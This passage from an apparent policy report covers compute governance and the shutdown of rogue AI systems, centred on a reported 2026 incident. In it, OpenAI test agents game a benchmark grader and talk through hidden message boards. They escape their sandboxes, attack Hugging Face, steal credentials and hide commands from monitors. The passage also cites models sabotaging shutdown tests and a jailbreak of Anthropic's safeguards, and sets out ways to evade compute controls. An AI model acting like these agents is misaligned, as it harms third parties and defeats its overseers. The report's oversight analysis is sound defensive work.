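| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.6 months | 2.8 × 10²² | 10 hours |

At either rate, the model becomes legal to train within a year unless the government lowers the threshold. A lower threshold helps only where someone monitors the use of compute. A hidden cluster of 16 such chips could perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year, 1/200 of the original limit. Better algorithms would close that gap in 4.8 years at the low estimate and 1.3 years at the high one.

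The two estimates therefore imply very different policies. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a regulator who revises the threshold annually might keep up for several years. If it falls by a factor of 60, the limit after two years would be about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and enforcing it would mean supervising a great deal of ordinary research. The higher figure is an estimate of catch-up progress, or how quickly developers can match what others have already achieved, so it may overstate how fast the compute needed for a new ability falls before anyone has reached it.

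*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, using a broad set of tests. Whenever a model matched an earlier one's performance with less compute, the panel would lower the threshold accordingly. The EU AI Act already lets the European Commission update its thresholds without the full approval of Parliament. The panel could respond only after someone had demonstrated an improvement, so the threshold would always lag behind the best unpublished algorithms.

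### Ways around the limit

Distributed training splits a run among several sites, each small enough to escape monitoring. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, an update is 200 gigabytes. If each step lasts ten seconds, sending an update after every step takes 160 gigabits a second, but sending one every 500 steps takes about 0.3 gigabits a second, which an ordinary business connection can carry. One of the 2026 projects Barnett cites trained a model with 72 billion weights among participants connected over the internet.

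Governments could respond by limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, since each site must hold a full copy of the model in the simplest version of the method. They could also limit the size of these clusters further or have internet providers look for suspicious traffic. Barnett thinks competent adversaries might be able to hide it.

Inference scaling is another way around a training threshold. A developer can make an existing model more capable by letting it work on a problem for longer, as current reasoning models do, and the threshold doesn't count that computation. Overseers might then have to monitor inference too. But if making a model dangerous this way took a great deal of compute, only large clusters could do it, and those would already be supervised under Barnett's plan.

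Smuggling removes chips from the records. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

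Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows what share of the smuggling becomes public. Public allegations alone account for almost 300,000, though prosecutors have yet to prove most of the allegations in court. Trade statistics also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

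These quantities are large enough to matter for a training limit. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months. A single shipment of the largest kind Grunewald describes would supply enough chips for that run, if the buyer kept them together.

Open-weight models remove the need for a training run. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability index. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. If the gap stays that small, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may appear in a downloadable one within half a year. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, according to Semafor's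 *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Most people who download the strongest open models can't run them at home. The weights of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, fill about 1.56 terabytes, and running them takes at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on a single server scores ten points lower than the best open model overall, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points lower. But eight GB300s are far below the limit in the new US rule, so controls aimed at large clusters would not stop a company or a criminal group with a modest budget.

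### Repairs and the laws behind them

The most advanced proposal is location verification, which relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to a chip and measures how long the chip takes to reply with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen that claims to be in Kuala Lumpur, some 2,500 kilometers away, would need about 25 milliseconds to answer a server there. A smuggler can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, by delaying the reply.

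A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, so Barnett wants new chips to stop working unless they regularly prove their location. On-chip licensing, the idea behind Petrie's off switches, goes further: a chip would need periodic permission to run at all. In a related design, the chip would count its own operations and stop at a limit.

Inspectors would use workload monitoring to learn what the chips are doing, especially whether they are training a model or running one. They could infer this from outside measurements or read it from software or special circuits. If countries trusted none of these methods, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let rivals check that the chips have no power, which would end useful inference as well as training.

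Barnett and colleagues graded how ready tools for restricting compute were in 2025. They saw no technical obstacle to tracking shipments, inspecting data centers, setting compute thresholds or imposing restrictions on whole data centers. They expected chips that can run models but not efficiently train them to need significant work. They gave their lowest grade, which meant a tool had no working prototype, to location tracking and usage controls built into chips and to monitoring by software. That grade was too low for basic location checks, which developers had already demonstrated on H100s, according to Transformer. It is still fair for mechanisms that have to withstand a government trying to defeat them.

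Nvidia has since started to require location checks itself. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said some overseas cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which already covers more than 100,000 processors. That is a small part of a world stock equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Customers use the tool to verify their own chips for government audits, so it will probably do more to show that honest customers comply than to find smuggled chips.

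Congress may soon require tracking. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three bills to the annual defense bill. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and press allies to do the same.

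None of the three bills is law yet, and all of them will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027, as VOA's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* explains. Nineteen months after lawmakers first introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, American chips still don't have to report their location.

Enforcement may need people as much as technology. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* reports that the Commerce Department had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia in 2025. In May 2026 the Senate passed a separate bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their reports, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

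### Objections on security, privacy and sales

Any mechanism that can disable chips remotely is also a target. An attacker who captured the licensing system could shut down data centers in many countries at once, and a government could threaten to do the same during a trade dispute. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman asks whether the rest of the world can accept the risk of American tracking and remote shutdown. This is a strong objection to on-chip licensing but a much weaker one to the Chip Security Act, which mainly requires reporting a chip's location.

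Workload monitoring also raises greater privacy concerns than location checks. Location checks reveal where a company keeps its chips, which most governments could find out anyway for a large data center. Workload monitoring could expose trade secrets or military work, so countries may refuse it. Under Barnett's plan, refusal by one major power could cause the whole arrangement to fail.

The objection with the most political support is that controls will reduce American companies' sales and push customers to buy elsewhere. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares the bills with a law he voted for in 1998. That law put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026,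 up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He also cites the Semiconductor Industry Association's warning that the proposed chip-security mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia's decision to require location checks has weakened the claim that they are infeasible. The satellite comparison is more serious, but it depends on how soon competitors can replace the American product. Huawei's shipment figures sound large because they count chips rather than computing power. The Hudson Institute says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best, and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. At that level of output, customers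 outside China could hardly switch to Huawei in large numbers. Over a decade, the controls may well speed up the growth of a rival industry, which would hurt compute governance by giving overseers another supply chain to watch.

### Why compute may still be the best lever

The alternatives to controlling compute have worse weaknesses. Once model weights leak, no one can recall them. Limits on research require governments to monitor people and ideas, and these limits would work poorly if AI systems did the research. Chips are still comparatively scarce and traceable. Smuggling on the scale Epoch AI estimates is a serious failure, but it amounts to about 3% of the world's AI compute.

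Restricting access to chips still has some value after a dangerous model escapes. One copy of a model like Kimi K3 needs eight expensive chips, so an attacker would need about 8,000 to run a thousand copies. Few places can supply that many without their owners noticing. Restrictions could therefore limit the damage by keeping the number of copies small, even if they failed to prevent the first one. This would help most against attacks that depend on scale, such as breaking into thousands of networks at once, and least if a single copy could do the harm, for instance by explaining how to make a biological weapon.

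The best preparation may be to keep chips in a few large data centers, whose operators can end a dangerous job in minutes. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and giving them access through the cloud instead. These buyers could still use the same computing power, but the operators would gain even more power over everyone who needs AI, and a mistaken order to one of them would affect more customers.

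## Stopping a system that is already running

An operator who can end a dangerous job in minutes must first identify it. A full shutdown takes about seven steps: noticing the behavior, tracing it to a system, deciding to stop it, stopping its processes, revoking the credentials it has collected, finding other copies, and verifying that the activity has ended. "Kill switch" usually refers only to the fourth step, stopping the processes. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 tested all seven steps.

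### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent one used only for internal research. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw, and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks.

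Some of those tasks were impossible, and agents that were stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Two researchers from the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did next. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents found a way to leave one another messages on an internal service that supplied software packages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Their main aim was to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

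OpenAI's report gives most of the times below. The time of the last action comes from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as summarized in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to OpenAI's package service |
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders trace an alert to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue |
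| July 5 | OpenAI takes the package service offline after it crashes, and revokes the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents extract data from Hugging Face's production systems for the first time |
| July 11, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on those systems |
| July 13, 14:14 | The last recorded action takes place, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
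| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face |

The activity began well before the attack. Agents first wrote a file to the package service on April 20, left their first message there on May 12, and used the service to reach the internet on May 26.

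### Noticing the behavior

OpenAI missed several early signs. Around May 26, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and accessing the internet without permission. The alert of June 27 and the crash of July 4 followed. OpenAI still did not notice the attack on Hugging Face as it happened. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the company's monitoring was inadequate and never warned the researchers running the test.

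Hugging Face noticed the attack, but it is hard to say how quickly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a language model that sorts security signals and says that connecting those signals exposed the attack. The later technical timeline is more critical. According to noze, several security tools raised signals, but nobody connected them or gave them a high enough priority during the attack.

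The accounts also differ on when Hugging Face detected the attack. The disclosure, published on a Thursday, says "earlier this week", which suggests Monday, July 13. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests Saturday, July 11. Perhaps the first signals arrived on Saturday and staff understood them only on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

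A system that hides its activity is harder to catch. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors ultimately see. Both can be true only if the disguised commands left those logs intact, and the outside researchers did not check OpenAI's report. The agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic grader, and an agent trying to deceive the security team might hide its activity better.

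OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. The company improved its methods for finding this behavior after it knew what to look for, so its claim is good evidence that the monitoring would catch a repeat of the same incident, but weaker evidence that it would catch a new kind.

### Tracing it to a system

Hugging Face could see the attack but not where it came from. The agents worked through many short-lived sandboxes and passed their instructions through public websites. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on July 16, it didn't know which model was behind the attack, or whether it was a commercial model or an open-weight one running without restrictions.

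The investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to go through, so they used AI to analyze them. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. A company that has no such model ready could need days for the same analysis.

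OpenAI had the opposite problem, since it had the agents but didn't know about the attack. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected its data. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face again about Hugging Face credentials it had found while investigating its own systems. OpenAI wanted the credentials revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation.

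The two companies identified the source by comparing what they had found, and they were partly lucky. If OpenAI's agents had not left stolen credentials where its investigators could find them, identifying the source might have taken much longer. A shared channel for reporting such evidence would probably have helped more than a faster off switch.

Hugging Face could protect itself without knowing the source of the attack. It closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. But a victim can remove an attacker only from its own systems. Hugging Face could not stop the agents' runs at OpenAI, where the tests continued for six more days.

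### Deciding to stop

The most damaging decision came on June 27, two weeks before agents reached Hugging Face's production systems, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's responders had already noticed the behavior, traced it to the right test, and seen that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network.

OpenAI does not explain that advice. A likely reason is that the agents were taking a hacking test, so responders expected to see hacking. The company says its incident response leaders still did not understand why the message board mattered in early July. After the crash they treated the matter as a security flaw, fixed it and let the tests resume.

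OpenAI's new rules address the problem of stopping a running system more directly than better sensors would. The company is defining which behaviors staff must escalate and who may pause or end an activity. It is also working on a system that ends a test automatically if the people it pages do not respond. Axios reports that the eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

Automatic shutdown makes sense for internal tests, where a false alarm wastes some computing time and delays a result. It would be riskier for a product that hospitals use. An attacker could also try to set off false alarms.

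On July 19, OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes to stop the runs after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, and took full control of a machine outside their sandbox. They stole the secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. A faster decision could have prevented the theft if the company's new 30-minute rule had been in force and responders had paused the right runs.

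### Stopping the processes

Once OpenAI decided to act, it had little trouble stopping the agents. Responders stopped the active ExploitGym runs, and by July 20 they had blocked anyone from starting new ones. They also shut down six workloads the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that served as message boards, and cut off outside network access from the research environment. OpenAI didn't need anyone else's permission because the agents ran on its own computers.

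Stopping the activity was hard because it spanned several models and many separate runs, so halting one agent or one run would have left the others going. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt tests across the whole company by type of task, agent or workload, which suggests that its responders had no quick way to do this in July.

A running model might also interfere with its own shutdown. In 2025 tests by the nonprofit Palisade Research, some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, occasionally even when told to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind attributed this mainly to the prompts being unclear about which instruction took priority. Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but did not stop it in every model.

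OpenAI's account describes no attempt by the agents to block their own shutdown. The agents did leave software on Hugging Face's machines that kept checking for new commands. Stopping a model does not remove the programs it has installed elsewhere, and another agent or a human criminal could take them over.

### Revoking credentials

By July 13 the agents held credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, source code and internal messaging system. OpenAI could stop the agents, but only the owners of these accounts could revoke the credentials. So if an agent breaks into a hundred companies, each company still has to revoke the credentials the agent obtained, even after the agent is stopped.

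They also have to know what the agent took. The agents had encoded the data they stole, and noze reports that a simple search of Hugging Face's logs recovered only 25% of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest once they worked out the encoding. Relying on the simple search would have left three quarters of the secrets in use. This is a good reason to replace every credential an intruder could have reached, as Hugging Face began to do, even though that disrupts more of the company's work.

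The same problem occurred on OpenAI's own systems. On July 13, agents stole a key that could create administrator passes for the package service and left a copy in the service's storage. They stopped using the key, but it still worked six days later, when agents running on a different model found it and used it to regain administrator access.

### Finding copies and verifying the end

A developer usually has many versions of a model because it saves checkpoints (snapshots of the weights) during training and trains new models from old ones. OpenAI reported that by July 23 it had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and inference for the model and others derived from it. On July 29 it found that one more checkpoint from the same family was still running, with little traffic.

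After OpenAI believed it had shut down every copy, it took six days to find one remaining on its own computers. Finding copies on strangers' computers would be far harder.

Verification had already failed once, earlier in the month. OpenAI closed the flaws it knew about on July 5 and 6 and restarted its tests on July 7. The agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8. Responders had confirmed that the old route was closed, but not that the agents would stop looking for another. The research model had trained during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were available. OpenAI found that training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication, and replacing the server did not change what the model had learned.

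A better check is to look for the harmful activity itself. Hugging Face used records of network traffic to rule out a bulk theft from the internal database of its dataset server. It also compared its published software with known good versions to make sure agents had not altered it. Such checks can still miss a route nobody recorded. OpenAI was more careful the second time, and now requires a separate review before turning any of the affected models back on.

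### Where the time went

OpenAI began stopping the tests 205 hours after its agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems. The alert came at hour 199, so 97% of the delay passed before OpenAI knew it had an urgent problem. The delay came from detection, attribution and the earlier decision not to act, rather than from the shutdown mechanism.

OpenAI's detection was worse than even these figures suggest. The alert of July 19 concerned an attack on the company's own systems, and the attack on Hugging Face had ended almost six days earlier, so an instant off switch at OpenAI, used at the moment of that alert, would not have shortened it.

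Hugging Face deserves most of the credit for ending the attack, but the attack may have already become much smaller by then. The agents averaged about 320 recorded actions an hour on July 11, 160 on July 12 and 80 on July 13 before Hugging Face cut them off. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had ended early on July 12, for reasons they could not determine.

The incident is also weak evidence of how a company would behave if stopping were expensive, because OpenAI was halting an internal test and had no paying customers to lose. The weights stayed on its own servers, so it didn't have to ask anyone else to act.

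### The six-rung ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, considers what to do when a developer can't or won't stop a system. It orders the possible responses so that each is generally blunter and more costly than the one before, ending with cutting the power.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | How it can fail |
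|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or the company deploying the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect the system or revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that no person knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer does not control |
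| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, does not respond or has itself been compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Network companies, internet exchanges and the data center's landlord | Many private companies have to act, and one missed connection can defeat the effort |
| 6 | Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

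In the July incident, OpenAI failed on the first rung and succeeded on the second and third once it tried them. Hugging Face, the victim, ended the attack on itself, but the ladder leaves out actions by victims. This omission matters because thousands of potential victims can defend themselves without waiting for a developer, a court or a utility, though each protects only itself.

Colgan and colleagues see four ways the earlier rungs could all fail. The developer might be unwilling to act, the developer might be unable to act, the system might have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or the people in charge might not agree in time that they had lost control. A capable system could bring about all four by deceiving, persuading or threatening those people, so they could happen together as a common-cause failure, with an adversary as the cause.

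### A case in the middle range

The white paper focuses on a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. It sets aside emergencies that threaten civilization, since officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in those cases.

In its example, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model to run privately and adapts it for commercial hacking work. The firm rents space in a colocation data center, a building where many companies keep their servers. The license restricts what the firm may build but gives the developer no way to switch the system off. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments that it presents as consulting fees. It creates new credentials under the firm's own billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can access. It also feeds the firm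 false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

If the first three rungs have failed and the data center's operator won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is a court order. They consider a power cut a weak backup at best.

The white paper's example is plausible but depends on an unusual license, because developers of the strongest closed models mostly keep control of the weights. An open-weight model would lead to the same situation without any license, so that case may be more likely.

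The example also depends on the operator refusing to help. Refusal is less plausible once investigators can show that a customer's servers are attacking hospitals, because the operator would risk liability and damage to its reputation. Delay is a more realistic danger, since the operator's lawyers might want proof and the firm, misled by its false logs, would deny the attacks in good faith.

### Cutting the network and the power

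Forcing a site off the network takes more cooperation than cutting its power. Suppose a data center has five outside connections, each run by a different company, and each company has a 90% chance of acting within the hour. If their responses are independent, the chance that all five go down in time is only 59%. The operator could cut all five from inside the building, so its cooperation is very valuable.

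Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. These include difficulty finding the hardware, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Finding the hardware is the first step, and it is hard because a model can run at many small, inconspicuous sites.

The legal problem is mostly speed. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the American power grid do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computer program in one building endangering people thousands of miles away. Authorities could eventually get a court order, but the AI might copy itself elsewhere first.

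Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. According to DW, the kill-switch bill in Congress would have AI companies disable or slow down the technical processes behind a rogue agent, rather than cut off the electricity supply.

Even a lawful order might not stop the machines. The white paper cites two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Similarly, in July 2024, a transmission line fault in Northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to their own supplies, removing some 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Batteries usually supply power for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and the fuel on site commonly lasts a day or more.

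To stop a site quickly, someone would have to disable its generators as well as cut grid power. But anyone with that access could probably switch off the dangerous servers directly and leave the other tenants running. A grid cut is therefore most useful when officials cannot enter the building and have time to wait for the generators to run out of fuel. They would also have to prevent new fuel deliveries.

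Cutting power to a large data center could cause trouble well beyond the building. Power plants have to match demand from moment to moment, and a large site that suddenly stops drawing power upsets the balance. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued a serious warning about data centers. Roberts (2026), in *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?*, explains that they can stop drawing hundreds of megawatts almost instantly, and that the disturbance can lead to widespread blackouts. Disconnecting several large sites at once, without warning, might black out the hospitals that officials were trying to protect. Grid operators could reduce the danger by lowering a site's supply in stages, if they had planned for it.

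### Global last resorts

None of the six rungs would stop a system that had spread to computers around the world. Vermeer, the RAND scientist who suggested that stopping a system locally might be as easy as pulling a plug, made a preliminary study of three technical options for that case: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI tools used against the rogue system.

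The pulse would come from a nuclear weapon exploding high above the atmosphere. It could damage electronics and power lines over everything within its line of sight. At a height of 400 kilometers, its line of sight would cover a circle about 2,200 kilometers in radius, or 3% of the Earth's surface. Covering the whole planet would take at least 34 explosions, and more in practice, because the circles would have to overlap and the pulse is weaker toward the edge.

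The United States set off a 1.4-megaton weapon at that height in 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away, and its radiation disabled several satellites. Modern societies depend much more on electronics, so a deliberate attack of this kind could cut off water, medical care and food for very large numbers of people. Shielded data centers might survive an attack that disabled ordinary hospitals. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the launches for the start of a war.

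A global internet shutdown would reach far more machines with less permanent damage, but it would stop only their communication. A copy with its own chips and electricity could keep running, and private networks might keep some copies in contact. Nobody can order the shutdown centrally, because the internet consists of tens of thousands of independently run networks. Payments, deliveries and much emergency communication would fail, along with the channels responders needed to coordinate the cleanup. Any copies the responders missed could resume their work when the connections came back.

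Specialized AI tools could in principle follow the rogue system wherever it went and remove it, or compete with it for computing power. They would do the least damage if they worked. But to reach every copy, they would have to access computers without their owners' consent, and they might behave in unintended ways.

A small precedent is Welchia, a computer worm released in 2003 that removed another worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's fix for the flaw both had used. Welchia generated so much traffic that it overloaded many of the networks it was supposed to help. A tool strong enough to defeat an advanced AI system could do far more damage, and defenders would have to build and test it before the emergency.

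The first two options could themselves cause a catastrophe, and no reliable version of the third exists yet. They make sense only against a threat so severe that almost any other outcome would be better, and officials might not be sure they faced such a threat until it was too late to act.

### Systems that cannot quickly move

The argument that a shutdown is unlikely to work is strongest for systems that can move faster than people can respond. Colgan and colleagues accept this argument for such systems, and limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly restart elsewhere. An ordinary shutdown can still stop those agents.

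An agent whose model runs on the developer's servers still depends on those servers if it moves its harness to another computer. To become independent, it would have to copy the weights or switch to another model.

A terabyte of weights, about the size of the top open models, would take 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, and more than nine days at 10 megabits a second. The slowest of these connections could still carry about 300 text answers a second, at 4 kilobytes each. A developer could therefore serve many customers over a connection too slow for a quick theft of the weights, provided that it had blocked every other way out.

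The copy would also need suitable chips to run on, which the agent would have to rent, steal access to or persuade someone to provide. The best time to act is before the agent has a second place to run.

OpenAI's agents entered other companies' networks and used computers there, but OpenAI does not report that the model's weights were copied to outside machines. As far as its account shows, the agents still depended on inference inside the company, so OpenAI could have stopped them on any day of the attack if it had known what they were doing. In such a case, a warning one day earlier would help more than being able to cut power to the building.

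## When a lever works but is too costly to pull

OpenAI lost some computing time but no paying customers when it stopped its tests in July 2026. Anthropic had a much more disruptive shutdown a month earlier. On June 12, under a US government order, the company withdrew two models from every customer within hours. The lever worked, but people still disagree about whether the danger justified the disruption.

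### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

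Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. On June 11 Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that he did so that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

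On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a license to give any foreign national access to either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

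American citizens and permanent residents could still legally use the models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its older models stayed available.

### What the two sides said about the danger

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Digital Today reports that officials had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings before acting. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", as quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

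The government also distrusted Anthropic. Weeks earlier, officials had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

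Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow. It essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too, and Anthropic later found in tests that Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could as well. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

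Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with access to the other models could check it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

The comparison is convincing about this one jailbreak, but it doesn't settle the broader worry that a better jailbreak of Fable 5 would give the public the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, since both products use the same model. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But Amazon's finding was weak evidence that this was about to happen. Government and private testers had already attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal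 jailbreak.

### The return of the models

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The model with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could choose who used it.

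The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after more than 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, so the dispute still inconveniences customers.

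Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. It is drafting a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of the four proposed criteria is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do. Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge that on June 12.

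### Customers and foreign governments

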